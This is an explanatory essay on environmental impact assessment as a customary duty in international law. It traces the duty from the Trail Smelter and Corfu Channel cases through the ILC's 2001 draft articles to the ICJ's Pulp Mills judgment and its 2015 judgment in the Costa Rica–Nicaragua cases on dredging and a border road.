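# Environmental impact assessment as a customary duty before hazardous activities, and whether it could extend to AI models

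## What is an environmental impact assessment, and how did it become a matter for international law?

An environmental impact assessment (EIA) is a study, done before a project goes ahead, of how the project may harm the environment and how to avoid that harm. Most countries make such studies compulsory, and almost every national system is now based on legislation, according to UN Environment's *Assessing Environmental Impacts* (2018), a review of EIA laws around the world. For most projects, this is a domestic matter between a developer, an authority and the people who live nearby. International law applies when the project could harm another country. A state that lets a factory open on its bank of a shared river has obligations to the people on the far bank, but for decades it was unclear whether these included an assessment beforehand.

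### The stages of an assessment

The details of an environmental impact assessment vary, but the steps come in much the same order everywhere. A company might want to dig gravel out of a hillside upstream of a small town.

The first stage is *screening*, a quick check of whether the project needs a full assessment. (Between states, the question at this stage is whether the activity carries a risk of significant harm across a border.) Suppose the quarry is big enough to need a full assessment. In *scoping*, the authority and the company decide which effects to study, here silt in the river, dust and lorry traffic. In the *study*, consultants measure how clear the river is now, predict how much silt the digging would add, compare the hillside with other sites and look for ways to limit the damage, such as ponds in which the silt can settle. They write a report, which the authority and the townspeople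 examine at the *review* stage. Someone might notice, for example, that the consultants took every water sample in the wet season. The authority then makes its *decision*. It may refuse a permit, or grant one on condition that the company builds the ponds. In *follow-up*, once digging starts, someone keeps sampling the river to check whether the company built what it promised and whether the silt prediction was accurate.

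Lists of the stages differ in length but hardly in substance. *Impact Assessment*, a guidance page for the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity, lists seven because it counts writing the report as a separate stage. Practitioners care more about timing. The definition of EIA in *Principles of Environmental Impact Assessment Best Practice*, guidance from their professional body, the International Association for Impact Assessment (IAIA), places the work before "major decisions being taken and commitments made".

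An EIA does not bind the authority to a particular decision. Officials may read that the quarry will harm the river and still approve it for the sake of jobs. According to UN Environment, an EIA is meant to ensure that they have the critical information when they decide. EIAs often fail to do even that. The developer usually pays for the study, which tends to bias it in the developer's favour, and the study often arrives after the real decision has been made.

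### Harm to neighbours

States were arguing about cross-border damage long before EIAs existed. In the 1920s and 1930s, a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, released sulphur dioxide that drifted south and damaged crops and trees in the US state of Washington. Canada and the United States took the dispute to arbitration. In its final award, in 1941, the tribunal held that no state has the right to use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in the territory of another. Although a private company owned the smelter, the tribunal held that Canada had a duty to ensure the company's conduct met Canada's obligations under international law.

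The arbitrators also had a long scientific investigation of the smoke, which they thought was probably the most thorough of its kind. In its *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001), the International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that codifies and develops international law, treats that investigation as early evidence of the importance of assessment. The precedent is slightly awkward because the scientists were studying damage that had already happened, and the Commission conceded that the link to liability for risk may not be direct.

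The second case concerned naval mines, not the environment. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in the Corfu Channel, in Albanian waters. Albania denied laying them. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, concluded in 1949 that nobody could have laid the minefield without Albania's knowledge, and that Albania should have warned approaching ships. The Court held that a state must not "allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate the rights of other states.

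Governments stated this idea as a general principle about the environment at the UN's 1972 Stockholm conference. Principle 21 of the Stockholm Declaration recognises each state's right to exploit its own resources and its responsibility to ensure that activities under its jurisdiction or control do not damage the environment of other states. The ICJ confirmed in a 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons that this responsibility was part of international law.

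The duty to prevent harm is a duty of *due diligence*. The state must make a proper effort, but it does not guarantee success, because no government can ensure that nothing will ever leak. Lawyers call this an obligation of conduct, as opposed to an obligation of result. Similarly, a surgeon whose patient dies is judged on whether the operation was done with proper care.

The International Law Commission defined proper care as what one would expect of "a good Government", with laws on the subject and enough of an administration to enforce them. The more dangerous the activity, the more care the state owes. The standard rises as science and technology advance, and the Commission expected more of rich states than of poor ones, though poverty does not excuse a state altogether. A state also cannot meet the standard simply by taking its usual care. In the *Alabama* arbitration of 1872, over warships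 that British yards had built for the Confederacy, Britain argued that due diligence meant the care governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. The tribunal leaned towards the more demanding American definition, and objected that the British one overlooked a state's duty to amend inadequate laws. The International Court of Justice still used due diligence as the standard of conduct in its 2025 advisory opinion on global warming, *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change*.

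The duty also has a threshold, and international law tolerates most of the effects that neighbouring states have on each other. A state has to prevent *significant transboundary harm*, which is harm above a minor level that an activity in one state causes in another. In the Commission's account, "significant" means more than detectable, but the harm need not be serious or substantial. It has to be a real detriment to something like health, property, farming or the environment, and measurable by objective standards. Deciding what is significant still involves a value judgement, which can change as people come to understand a resource better or value it more. The two states need not share a border, and the victim may be a ship on the high seas. The Commission limited its articles to harm caused by an activity's physical consequences, mainly to exclude complaints about things like another country's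 monetary policy.

Because prevention is about the future, the Commission also defined the risk of such harm, combining how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. The definition covers a quarry that will very probably foul a neighbour's drinking water, and an installation with a small chance of causing a disaster. It does not cover a very small chance of harm that would be significant but not disastrous.

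### Why prevention leads to assessment

Albania was at fault because it knew about the mines. But if a government's duty depended only on what it knew, it would be safest from blame if it never asked what a new chemical plant might release.

The Commission struggled with this for years. In 1989 Julio Barbosa, then its special rapporteur (the member who prepares the drafts), proposed that a state should answer only for activities it "knew or had means of knowing" about, according to *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* by Sreenivasa Rao Pemmaraju (2023), his successor in the final phase. A later version presumed that the state knew unless there was evidence to the contrary. That did not satisfy many developing countries. They had in mind the gas disaster at Bhopal, in India, at a plant controlled by the American company Union Carbide, and they doubted that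 a host government could always find out what risks a multinational was creating on its territory.

The 2001 articles define risk objectively. An activity is legally risky if a properly informed observer saw or ought to have seen the danger, even if the people running it are unaware of it. States are not responsible for consequences that nobody could have foreseen, but they have a continuing obligation to identify dangerous activities in their territory. It is hard to see how a government could meet that obligation without some kind of assessment.

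The Commission preferred prevention because money paid after an accident often cannot restore what the accident destroyed. In practice, prevention requires an assessment, because a state with a duty to take "all appropriate measures" cannot tell which measures are appropriate until someone has worked out what could go wrong. In the quarry example, nobody would think of building ponds without first considering silt.

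### From an American statute to a UN draft

The assessment procedure came from domestic law. The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 contained the first legal requirement to assess a development's environmental effects before approving it. Canada and several European countries followed, and in 1985 a European Community directive set a minimum standard for member states. By the mid-1990s, some 70 developing countries had some form of legislation on environmental impact assessment. UN Environment notes that the push for it in these countries often came from aid agencies and banks, whereas in most developed countries it came from civil society.

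States were slower to agree on EIA among themselves. The drafters at Stockholm discussed it while considering a duty to supply information when one state's actions threaten the environment of others. Governments worried that this duty would hinder economic development, and it was dropped. Ten years later, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea required its parties to assess planned activities that might seriously harm the marine environment.

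In 1987 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) issued a general model, *Goals and Principles of Environmental Impact Assessment*. Under these principles, states should not undertake or authorise an activity without considering its environmental effects at an early stage, and should carry out a full EIA where those effects are likely to be significant. If the assessment shows that another state's environment is at risk, the state planning the activity should notify that state "to the extent possible". The principles were non-binding guidelines, worded throughout with "should".

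The 1991 Espoo Convention is a binding treaty, negotiated under the UN's regional commission for Europe, that deals specifically with assessment across borders. Each party must set up an EIA procedure, with public participation, for listed activities, such as oil refineries and thermal power stations, that are likely to cause significant harm in another country. The parties must also notify the countries at risk. Unusually, they agreed in detail on what the assessment has to contain. But the treaty binds only the states that joined it, most of them European.

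A year later, at the Rio conference, governments from around the world adopted Principle 17 of the Rio Declaration. It provides that an EIA "shall be undertaken" whenever a planned activity will probably do significant damage to the environment and needs a decision from a national authority. "Shall" is stronger than UNEP's "should", but the Declaration is not a treaty. Principle 17 also describes EIA as a "national instrument" and does not mention borders. The duty to notify and consult other states is in a separate principle. The Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty also adopted in 1992, requires its parties to arrange for the assessment of projects that threaten biodiversity.

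The Commission's draft articles of 2001 combined these ideas. Under Article 7, a state would have to base any decision to authorise a hazardous activity on an assessment of the transboundary harm it might cause, "including any environmental impact assessment". The wording is deliberately wider than EIA because the assessment has to cover harm to people and property as well as the environment. The company can carry out the assessment, but the state is expected to name an authority to evaluate it and to accept responsibility for that authority's conclusions. If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm, the state must notify the countries likely to be affected and consult them on request, though they cannot veto the activity.

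### The position before 2010

Even together, these documents did not obviously create a rule for every state. A treaty binds only its parties. To bind other states, a duty has to be part of *customary international law*, the rules that bind states because states generally follow them and accept them as law.

The International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law* (2018) set out a two-part test for a customary rule. First, there must be a general practice, which has to be widespread, representative and consistent but need not be old. Second, states must follow the practice out of a sense of legal right or obligation, which lawyers call *opinio juris*. This second part separates law from habit. For example, governments everywhere roll out red carpets for visiting presidents, but they don't think international law requires it. Statutes, diplomatic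 letters and the actions of officials can all be evidence of practice. The conduct of companies and campaigners doesn't count as practice, though it may help in assessing what states do. Once a customary rule exists, it binds every state except one that objected clearly and persistently while the rule was forming.

By the 2000s it was easy to show that countries carried out assessments, but harder to show that they did so from a sense of legal obligation. A country might have an EIA law because its voters wanted one or because a development bank insisted, and neither reason shows a belief that international law required it. Under the Commission's tests, a rule that appears in many treaties may reflect custom but need not, and a conference declaration like Rio's cannot create custom by itself. A United Nations document (1997) on the principles of environmental law stated that the precise legal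 status of each principle was in many cases difficult to establish.

The 2001 articles did not close the gap. The International Law Commission's job is to develop the law as well as record it, so including Article 7 in its draft did not prove that the duty already existed. The UN General Assembly took note of the articles and left them as a draft. In 2015, the Commission's official page on the topic, *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, still listed no treaty based on them.

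Neighbouring states that both belonged to the Espoo Convention had a clear obligation to carry out EIAs. Those without such a treaty had a general duty to prevent significant harm, and probably had their own EIA statutes. There was also a good argument that due diligence required them to assess a project before building it, but the ICJ did not rule on this until April 2010, when it decided a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills on their shared river. The Court found that the practice of carrying out EIAs "has gained so much acceptance among States" that it may now be a requirement of general international law (quoted in Payne (2010), *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay*).

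## What did the Court decide in Pulp Mills?

In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), Argentina complained to the ICJ about two pulp mills planned for the Uruguayan bank of the river that separates the two countries. They had already signed a treaty, the 1975 Statute of the River Uruguay, and set up a joint commission (CARU, by its Spanish initials) to manage the river.

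Under the Statute, a country planning works that could affect the river or its water quality must first inform CARU, which has 30 days to decide whether the plan might significantly damage the other country. If CARU decides that it might, or cannot agree, the planning country must notify the other country and supply enough technical data for it to judge the probable impact. The other country has 180 days to respond. If it objects, the two have another 180 days to negotiate, after which either can go to the ICJ.

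The factories were pulp mills, which turn wood chips into the raw material for paper. The Spanish company ENCE proposed one near the Uruguayan town of Fray Bentos in 2002, and the Finnish company Botnia followed with a second, called Orion, a few kilometres downstream. According to Payne, the two mills were a $1.7 billion investment, the largest in Uruguay's history. Many Uruguayans wanted the jobs and export income. People on the Argentine side expected no economic benefit and feared for their farms and tourist trade. Protesters blockaded the bridges between the two countries.

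Uruguay did not follow the treaty procedure for either mill. ENCE gave the Uruguayan authorities an environmental impact assessment in July 2002, and CARU asked for a copy that October and again the next April. Uruguay sent a summary written for the public. It authorised the ENCE mill on 9 October 2003 and gave Argentina the full assessment 18 days later. Uruguay sent CARU nothing about Orion before granting the initial authorisation in February 2005. Argentina received the Orion file between August 2005 and January 2006, by which time Uruguay had also authorised the groundworks, the chimney and the concrete foundations.

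A joint technical group met twelve times without settling the dispute, and Argentina took it to the Court in May 2006. The Court refused Argentina's request to suspend construction while the case was pending. ENCE gave up its site that September. Botnia kept building, and its Orion mill started up in November 2007 and had been running for more than two years when the Court gave judgment.

The 1975 Statute gave the Court jurisdiction only over disputes about that treaty, and this limit affects everything the Court said about EIA. Argentina argued that the Statute imported the obligations in several other environmental treaties, but the Court disagreed. It also declined to consider complaints about noise and the look of the mill, and found nothing in the Statute about bad smells. The Court could still use other rules of international law to interpret the Statute's terms, and EIA came into the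 case this way because the Statute does not mention it.

### Paragraphs 203 to 205

The Court set out the duty to assess in three paragraphs. In paragraph 203 it noted that both governments accepted that Uruguay had to carry out an EIA for the Orion mill. They disagreed about what it had to contain. Argentina said that Uruguay had authorised the mill on the basis of unsatisfactory studies that did not cover all its potential impacts, and it relied on the Espoo Convention and UNEP's 1987 principles. Uruguay replied that international law required only an assessment of potential harm to people, property and the environment in other states. It argued that the rest was a national matter and that an assessment did not have to cover remote or purely speculative risks.

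In paragraph 204 the Court explained where the duty came from, starting with Article 41 of the Statute, which requires each country to protect the river's waters and prevent pollution by adopting appropriate rules and measures. In a 2009 judgment on navigation rights between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, the Court had held that the meaning of some treaty terms can evolve if the parties intended them to keep up with developments in the law. It now read the duty to "protect and preserve" in the same way, so its meaning had to reflect the practice of carrying out EIAs. States accepted that practice so widely "that it may now be considered a requirement under general international law" (that is, custom). The requirement applies where a proposed industrial activity risks a significant adverse impact across a border, "in particular, on a shared resource".

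The Court also reasoned that a country would not have exercised due diligence if it planned works liable to affect the river and did not assess their potential effects. This argument rests on the existing duty of prevention and does not depend on how many states carry out EIAs. But the Court's wording covers only works liable to affect this river.

Paragraph 205 contains three separate holdings, which lawyers have cited for very different purposes.

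- **Content.** Neither the Statute nor general international law specifies what an EIA must cover. Argentina and Uruguay had not joined the Espoo Convention. UNEP's principles were guidelines that each country had to take into account, but they asked only for detail in proportion to the likely environmental significance of the effects. So each state determines "the specific content" in its legislation or when authorising the project. It must have regard to the size and nature of the project, its likely harm, and the need for due diligence in the assessment itself.
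- **Timing.** The state must conduct the assessment before the project goes ahead.
- **Monitoring.** Once operations have started, "continuous monitoring of its effects on the environment shall be undertaken", where necessary throughout the project's life. The Court cited no authority for this and did not explain what the monitoring must cover.

Because the first holding refers to due diligence, a state cannot comply simply by passing a law that defines an EIA as a one-page form. A court can still ask whether the state took proper care over the study, and the judges went on to ask that about Orion.

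### How the Court tested Uruguay's assessment

Argentina first objected to the site. It said that Uruguay's EIA did not analyze alternatives, and that Fray Bentos was a bad place for a pulp mill. The river there is prone to sediment and excess nutrients, the current sometimes runs backwards, and the largest settlement on the river is nearby. Uruguay answered that Botnia had chosen the site because the river carries a particularly large volume of water there, which would dilute the waste. The site was also convenient for shipping and had local workers.

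The Court did not find a firm rule that an EIA must compare sites. UNEP's principles call for a description of practical alternatives "as appropriate", and the Court gave weight to that qualification. The ICJ's press release on the judgment omitted those two words, which makes the requirement sound stricter than it was. In any case, the Court was satisfied that Botnia had evaluated four sites in 2003, before settling on Fray Bentos. La Paloma had too little fresh water and was an important habitat for birds. At Paso de los Toros, the flow was too low in the dry season, other users might compete for the water, and there was little infrastructure. Nueva Palmira was close to homes and to places of recreational and cultural importance.

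The Court's evidence for this comparison was a September 2006 study for the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank's private-sector lender, which was helping to finance the mill. Uruguay had authorised Orion 19 months earlier. The study may well describe Botnia's 2003 choice accurately, but the Court did not point to a passage in Uruguay's own assessment where officials had weighed the four sites.

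The Court next considered whether the river at Fray Bentos could disperse the mill's effluent. It said that any decision on where to put such a plant should take into account the river's capacity to "receive, dilute and disperse" discharges. The two sides had modelled that capacity differently. Botnia's EIA used a two-dimensional model, which does not represent separate currents at different depths. Argentina built a three-dimensional model using sonar measurements of the current, taken at ten depths over about a year. EcoMetrix, the IFC's consultants, ran both kinds of model. Both governments agreed that the water there often flowed backwards or stood still, so the choice of model could affect a forecast of where the pollution would end up.

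The Court saw "no need to go into a detailed examination" of the models and looked instead to the water-quality standards that CARU had set for the river. It reasoned that CARU "must have taken into account" how much waste the river could absorb, including near Fray Bentos, and neither government had argued otherwise. The Court therefore could not find a violation unless Argentina showed that the mill's discharges exceeded the limits.

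Argentina had asked whether the forecast was good enough when Uruguay approved the mill. The Court instead looked at how the mill had performed since. This was a practical way to decide the case, and it was possible because Orion was already running and several teams were sampling the river. Judges hearing a challenge to an unbuilt factory would have only the forecasts, and *Pulp Mills* gives them little help in choosing between conflicting models.

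Argentina's remaining complaint was about consultation. Both governments thought that an EIA should include consulting the people likely to be affected, but Uruguay denied that the texts Argentina cited made this a legal obligation. The Court agreed with Uruguay, holding only that no such duty arose "from the instruments invoked by Argentina". It then found that Uruguay had consulted people anyway. Argentine organisations took part in meetings in December 2003 and May 2004. At a public hearing in Fray Bentos in December 2004, residents from both sides of the river handed in 138 documents with questions or concerns. The Court also counted more than 80 interviews by a mediation organisation that the IFC had hired, although these took place between June and November 2005, months after the authorisation.

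Commentators liked this part of the judgment least. Payne found it somewhat surprising, given the emphasis on consultation in modern treaties. McIntyre (2011), in *The World Court's Ongoing Contribution to International Water Law*, called it disappointing and confusing, because the texts Argentina cited included the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, and under the commentary to those articles states are expected to find out what the affected public thinks. Maljean-Dubois and Richard (2017), in *The International Court of Justice's Judgement of 20 April 2010*, objected that the Court is supposed to look for the applicable law itself, beyond what the parties invoke if necessary. Because the wording is narrow, a later court could still rely on other evidence to find a customary duty to consult.

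### A split result

The Court divided Uruguay's obligations into two groups. *Procedural obligations* are duties to take certain steps, such as informing, notifying and negotiating. *Substantive obligations* concern the harm itself, and in this case required Uruguay to protect the river from pollution. The Court found by 13 votes to 1 that Uruguay had breached its procedural obligations, and by 11 to 3 that it had not breached its substantive ones.

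Uruguay's procedural breaches were fairly plain. It authorised the mills without first informing CARU, and it allowed building to start while negotiations were continuing. It should also have sent Argentina the assessments, through CARU, before deciding that the projects were environmentally acceptable. Maljean-Dubois and Richard point out that this last requirement is stricter than the Espoo Convention, which does not list the assessment among the documents a state must send with its notification.

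In its defence, Uruguay said that CARU had heard about the mills from the companies, but the Court held that this could not replace information from the state. Uruguay also said that the two foreign ministers had agreed on a different procedure in March 2004, but it had never sent the information it promised under that agreement. The Court rejected Uruguay's argument that Argentina had accepted the construction of the mills by joining the technical talks in 2005. Uruguay did win on one important point, that the Statute gave Argentina no veto, so once the negotiations had failed in February 2006, Uruguay could go on building at its own risk.

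Argentina argued that the Statute took a *precautionary approach*, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to ignore a plausible serious risk, and that Uruguay should therefore have to prove the mill safe. The Court accepted that precaution might be relevant to interpreting the Statute, but it still required Argentina to prove its pollution claims.

The parties submitted extensive evidence, but the Court found "no conclusive evidence in the record" that Uruguay had lacked due diligence or that the mill had harmed the river. Argentina blamed phosphorus from the mill for an algal bloom in February 2009. According to Uruguay's figures, which Argentina did not dispute, the mill contributed about 15 of the roughly 19,000 tonnes of phosphorus that entered the river each year. Argentina also said that the mill had reduced the oxygen dissolved in the water, but it appears to have taken its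 numbers from a column measuring something else. A few readings were bad. On one day in January 2008, the effluent contained 13 milligrams per litre of chlorinated and similar compounds, above the limit of 6, but the Court saw no convincing evidence that this was more than an isolated episode.

Uruguay had to supervise Orion even though private companies owned and ran it. The Court held that due diligence under Article 41 means adopting suitable rules and enforcing them with "a certain level of vigilance" against both public and private operators.

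The Court treated its declaration that Uruguay had breached its procedural obligations as a sufficient remedy, and the mill stayed in place. Maljean-Dubois and Richard consider the line between procedure and substance artificial. The EIA shows how hard that line is to draw, since the Court dealt with it under both headings. *Procedure and Substance in International Environmental Law*, a European Society of International Law (ESIL) commentary, notes that the judges elsewhere clearly connected procedural duties with due diligence.

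In July 2010, the two presidents agreed to set up a committee of four scientists, two from each country, to assess the mill's environmental impact. But in 2013 Uruguay decided to let the mill increase production considerably, and Argentina threatened to go back to the Court.

The judges disagreed most sharply about how the Court handled the scientific evidence. In their *Joint dissenting opinion* (2010), Al-Khasawneh and Simma called the majority's method of evaluating it flawed. They said they could not tell whether the mill was polluting the river, and that the Court should have appointed its own experts or had the parties' experts cross-examined. Several of those experts had appeared as members of the legal teams, so nobody could question them as witnesses. The majority itself said it would have preferred them to appear as witnesses. Judge Yusuf (2010), who voted with the majority, also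 criticised its reluctance to appoint experts, and recalled a similar complaint by a dissenting judge almost 60 years earlier. McDermott, in *International Environmental Disputes and the Need for Court-Commissioned Independent Experts*, draws the same lesson from the case.

This criticism seems right about the flow models, where the Court had two incompatible technical accounts and did not choose between them. It is weaker on phosphorus, where the parties did not dispute the main figures.

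### Custom without a survey

The main legal criticism is that the Court announced a customary rule without showing that it existed. In paragraph 204, it referred to a practice widely accepted among states but gave no statute, treaty or government statement as an example. The only judgment it cited there was the 2009 one, which was about how to read treaties. It did not separately discuss opinio juris, the sense of legal obligation behind a practice. The Court's wording, "may now be considered", was also cautious for a rule meant to bind nearly every state.

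McIntyre welcomed the finding but wanted the Court to examine state practice in more detail. This would have let the Court discuss, among other things, the 1997 UN convention on international watercourses, which it never mentioned in the judgment. Maljean-Dubois and Richard think the Court "rightly infers" the duty. But they add that it did not specify whether the duty is customary or comes from Article 41, which matters considerably to countries that do not border the River Uruguay.

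The Court had good reason not to conduct a long survey of state practice. It had to interpret one treaty, and both parties to that treaty agreed that an EIA was necessary. Uruguay's position is also evidence for the rule. As the state accused of assessing badly, it had a strong reason to deny that international law required an assessment at all, but it accepted that state practice and the Commission's articles required one for harm across borders. That is close to a textbook example of opinio juris, although it comes from only one government. Because both sides accepted the rule, however, their lawyers had no reason to attack it and expose its weak points.

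EIA laws and treaties had spread before 2010, so the practice itself was not hard to find. McIntyre thinks the Court confirmed what many commentators had long suspected. The gap in the evidence is narrower than the critics sometimes suggest, and concerns whether states felt bound to study the effects on foreigners. A national law that makes a developer study the effects on local residents does not show that they did, and a survey would have had to separate the two.

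The due diligence argument avoids most of this trouble because it relies only on the duty of prevention, which the Court had already recognised as customary. It is probably the stronger of the two grounds. However, it supports a duty to make some serious assessment of the risk, not necessarily to follow the particular procedure that states call an EIA.

Judge Cançado Trindade, in his *Separate opinion* (2010), thought that the Court had overlooked "general principles of law", which its statute lists separately from treaties and custom. He counted prevention and precaution among these principles, and thought a judge could rely on such a principle without first showing that it had become custom. He voted with the majority but regretted that it had spent so much more effort on chemical substances than on principles.

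The missing survey probably did not lead the Court to the wrong answer on whether the duty exists, but it weakened the Court's account of what the duty requires. A survey of the world's EIA laws and treaties would have shown which elements recur, and the Court could then have asked whether states regarded any of them as compulsory. McIntyre found it unclear why a practice general enough to create the duty should have no bearing on the minimum content of an assessment.

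## When must a state carry out an assessment, and what is too late?

In *Pulp Mills*, both governments accepted that Uruguay had to assess the Orion mill, so the International Court of Justice did not have to decide how risky a project must be before the duty applies. It had to decide that five years later in *Certain Activities Carried Out by Nicaragua in the Border Area* (2015), a single judgment on two joined cases between Costa Rica and Nicaragua. Costa Rica complained that Nicaragua was dredging the river between them without a proper EIA, and Nicaragua complained that Costa Rica had started building a road along the bank without any assessment. The Court held that Costa Rica had needed an EIA and that Nicaragua had not.

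### Two projects on one river

The San Juan River runs from Lake Nicaragua to the Caribbean. Under an 1858 treaty, the water belongs to Nicaragua, but Costa Rica, which owns the right bank along the lower part of the river, may use the river for trade. Near the coast the river forks. About 90 per cent of the water flows through Costa Rica down the Colorado River, and the rest flows down the smaller Lower San Juan, where sediment can obstruct boats. Each country has a nearby wetland listed under the Ramsar Convention, a 1971 treaty that protects wetlands of international importance.

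In 2006 Nicaragua planned to deepen and widen the Lower San Juan for shipping. In 2010 it cut a new channel through land that Costa Rica also claimed, and stationed troops there. Costa Rica went to the Court that November. (The Court eventually decided that the land was Costa Rican, treated the new channel as a violation of Costa Rica's territory, and did not consider it under the EIA question.) Costa Rica began work on the road around the end of 2010, and Nicaragua brought its own case a year later.

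### The order of steps

In paragraphs 104 and 153, the Court set out what a state must do when it plans something that could affect a neighbour's environment.

1. Before it starts, the state must ascertain whether the activity carries a risk of significant transboundary harm.
2. If there is such a risk, the state must carry out an EIA.
3. If the EIA confirms the risk, the state must notify the country that could suffer the harm and consult it in good faith, where this is necessary to settle on measures to prevent or reduce the risk.

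The first step, screening, covers far more projects than the second. A footbridge over a border stream could affect the far bank, but a brief look should show that it poses no significant risk, so the second step is unnecessary. The Court required the state pursuing the activity, not its neighbour, to make an "objective evaluation of all the relevant circumstances". It did not prescribe a form for this evaluation, but a preliminary assessment is one way to do it.

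In *Pulp Mills* the Court referred only to a proposed "industrial activity", a term that does not easily cover dredging or a country road. In the later dredging and road cases, it held that the underlying principle applies to proposed activities generally, if they may have a significant adverse impact across a border. It stated this in one sentence and cited no state practice. The extension is still easy to defend, because the duty to prevent harm never depended on the type of project. Silt from a road can damage a neighbour's river as much as silt from a factory. However, the judges were still discussing harm to the environment.

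These disputes were also the first in which the duty applied independently of a treaty. In *Pulp Mills*, the Court had used it to interpret a treaty between the parties. Nicaragua invoked Article 14 of the Convention on Biological Diversity against the road, but the Court read that article as requiring states to introduce suitable assessment procedures, not to assess any particular activity. The case against Costa Rica therefore depended on customary law.

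Both countries broadly agreed that the customary duty existed, and the Court again made no survey of state practice. This bothered Judge Donoghue, who wrote in *Separate Opinion of Judge Donoghue* (2015) that she was not confident that practice and opinio juris supported a specific rule on EIA beyond the general duty of due diligence. She also thought that a state would be "hard pressed" to explain why it had gone ahead with a risky project without assessing the risk, so the difference matters less at this stage than it might seem.

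### How much risk is enough?

The majority did not define the risk that makes an EIA compulsory. In his separate opinion, Judge Bhandari regretted that international law offers almost no guidance on when one is required. He quoted the International Law Commission's definition of risk, but the majority did not adopt that definition when it set out the steps.

The Court's term, "risk", covers more than Principle 17 of the Rio Declaration, which applies to activities "likely" to have a significant impact. A 10 per cent chance of ruining a neighbour's fishery is a risk even though the harm is unlikely. A chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea had gone further in 2011, holding that due diligence applies even where the scientific evidence is insufficient, so long as there are plausible indications of a potential risk. The ESIL commentary points out that this approach would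 lower the threshold for an EIA, and that the Court did not engage with it.

The Court's treatment of the two sets of works is probably the most useful part of the judgment for a government that wants to know whether its project needs an EIA.

### The dredging

Costa Rica feared that a deeper Lower San Juan would draw water away from the Colorado River and thereby damage Costa Rica's protected wetland. Nicaragua had carried out what it called an Environmental Impact Study in 2006. Costa Rica argued that the study's analysis did not support its conclusion about the Colorado, and that the study did not cover the wetland at all. Costa Rica also cited an April 2011 report by a Ramsar Convention advisory mission, which recommended studying the environmental impacts before dredging. Nicaragua dismissed the report as a draft that the convention's secretariat had never finalised.

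The Court decided the question in paragraph 105. It described the 2006 study as a study of the programme's effects on Nicaragua's "own environment" that also concluded the dredging would not significantly affect the flow of the Colorado. Experts for both countries later agreed with that conclusion. After reviewing all the reports and testimony, the Court found that the programme planned in 2006 did not create a risk of significant transboundary harm, either to the Colorado or to the wetland. Nicaragua therefore did not have to carry out an EIA. Because it had no duty to assess, customary law did not require it to notify or consult Costa Rica either.

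The title of Nicaragua's study is a little misleading here. The Court held that Nicaragua did not need an EIA of the effects on Costa Rica, not that the study was an adequate one. The study's one relevant conclusion therefore served as screening for whether an EIA was required.

The finding also covers only the programme that the Court examined. The Court recorded Nicaragua's promise, made during the hearings, to carry out a new study before any substantial expansion of the dredging. Nicaragua said the study would assess the risk to Costa Rica, and that it would notify and consult Costa Rica as part of the process.

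### The road

In paragraph 155, the Court considered the road project as it stood at the end of 2010 and disagreed with Costa Rica's description of it as modest. Costa Rica had argued that the road was not a highway, that some of it followed existing tracks, and that at worst it could add some sediment to a river that already carried a great deal.

It first considered the scale of the road, which is nearly 160 km long and follows the river for 108.2 km. About half of the riverside stretch was completely new.

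The Court then considered the road's location. About half of the riverside stretch lies within 100 metres of the bank, nearly 18 km lies within 50 metres, and in places the road comes within 5 metres of the water. Much of the road would cross slopes, and almost a quarter would go through land that had been forest, where tree roots no longer hold the soil. The Court also considered the risk of hurricanes, tropical storms and earthquakes, any of which could wash more earth into the river.

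Finally, the Court considered the sensitivity of the surroundings. The road would pass through a Ramsar wetland in Costa Rica and close to another in Nicaragua, and the Court held that the presence of these protected sites "heightens the risk of significant damage". The main danger was that large amounts of sediment would enter the river and affect its ecology, water quality and the shape of its bed.

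On these facts the Court found a risk of significant transboundary harm, so Costa Rica had to carry out an EIA. An official could have assessed these factors in 2010 without advanced science, using a map, the engineering plans and a list of protected areas. But the Court didn't say how to weigh the factors or set any thresholds, so it is hard to tell whether the same road would have needed an EIA if it had been 500 metres from the river.

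As one of several defences, Costa Rica's counsel told the Court that officials had made a preliminary assessment when they decided to build the road, and had concluded that it posed no risk of significant harm. Such an assessment might have been an acceptable way to screen the project, but Costa Rica produced no evidence that anyone had made one.

### The emergency argument

Costa Rica also argued that it had faced an emergency. Nicaraguan forces had occupied the disputed land, and the road would give access to police posts and remote communities along the river, which Costa Rica might have to evacuate if fighting broke out. Costa Rican law exempted emergency works from assessment. Costa Rica said that this exemption should also apply under international law, because the Court had held in *Pulp Mills* that each state determines the content of an EIA in its own legislation.

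The Court rejected this use of *Pulp Mills*. National law helps to determine what an EIA must contain, but not whether international law requires one. Otherwise, a parliament could remove the international duty by passing broad enough exemptions.

Costa Rica also argued that international law itself contains an exemption for emergencies. The Court did not decide whether it does, because it did not think Costa Rica had shown an emergency that justified building without an EIA. The road would take years to finish and was still unfinished at the time of the judgment. It reached only part of the area Costa Rica said it might have to evacuate. Costa Rica had not shown an imminent threat of fighting in the regions the road crossed. The dispute over the occupied land was already before the Court, which issued temporary orders in March 2011. Costa Rica proclaimed the emergency on 21 February 2011,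 after the works had begun.

A state with a better case could still raise the point. If a dam were about to burst and engineers had two days to cut a relief channel towards the border, it would be strange to require a full EIA first. The Court mentioned the possibility that an emergency might only postpone the assessment until the danger has passed, which seems more sensible, but it did not decide that either.

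### What counts as too late

Costa Rica's last defence was that it had eventually studied the road, through an Environmental Management Plan in April 2012, an Environmental Diagnostic Assessment in November 2013 (about three years into construction) and a follow-up study in January 2015. The International Court of Justice held that these could not satisfy the duty because they dealt with the effects of stretches already built and suggested ways to reduce the damage, but did not evaluate the risk of future harm.

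In Costa Rica's case, the Court held that monitoring a project later does not replace assessing it beforehand. *Pulp Mills* might have seemed to help Costa Rica, because the Court had required monitoring there for as long as a project lasts, and it now referred to the EIA obligation as a continuous one. But the earlier assessment is meant to ensure that the project's design and execution keep the risk as low as possible. A study done after bulldozers have cut a road into a riverside slope can still show the engineers where to put the drains, but it is too late to help them choose a route further from the water.

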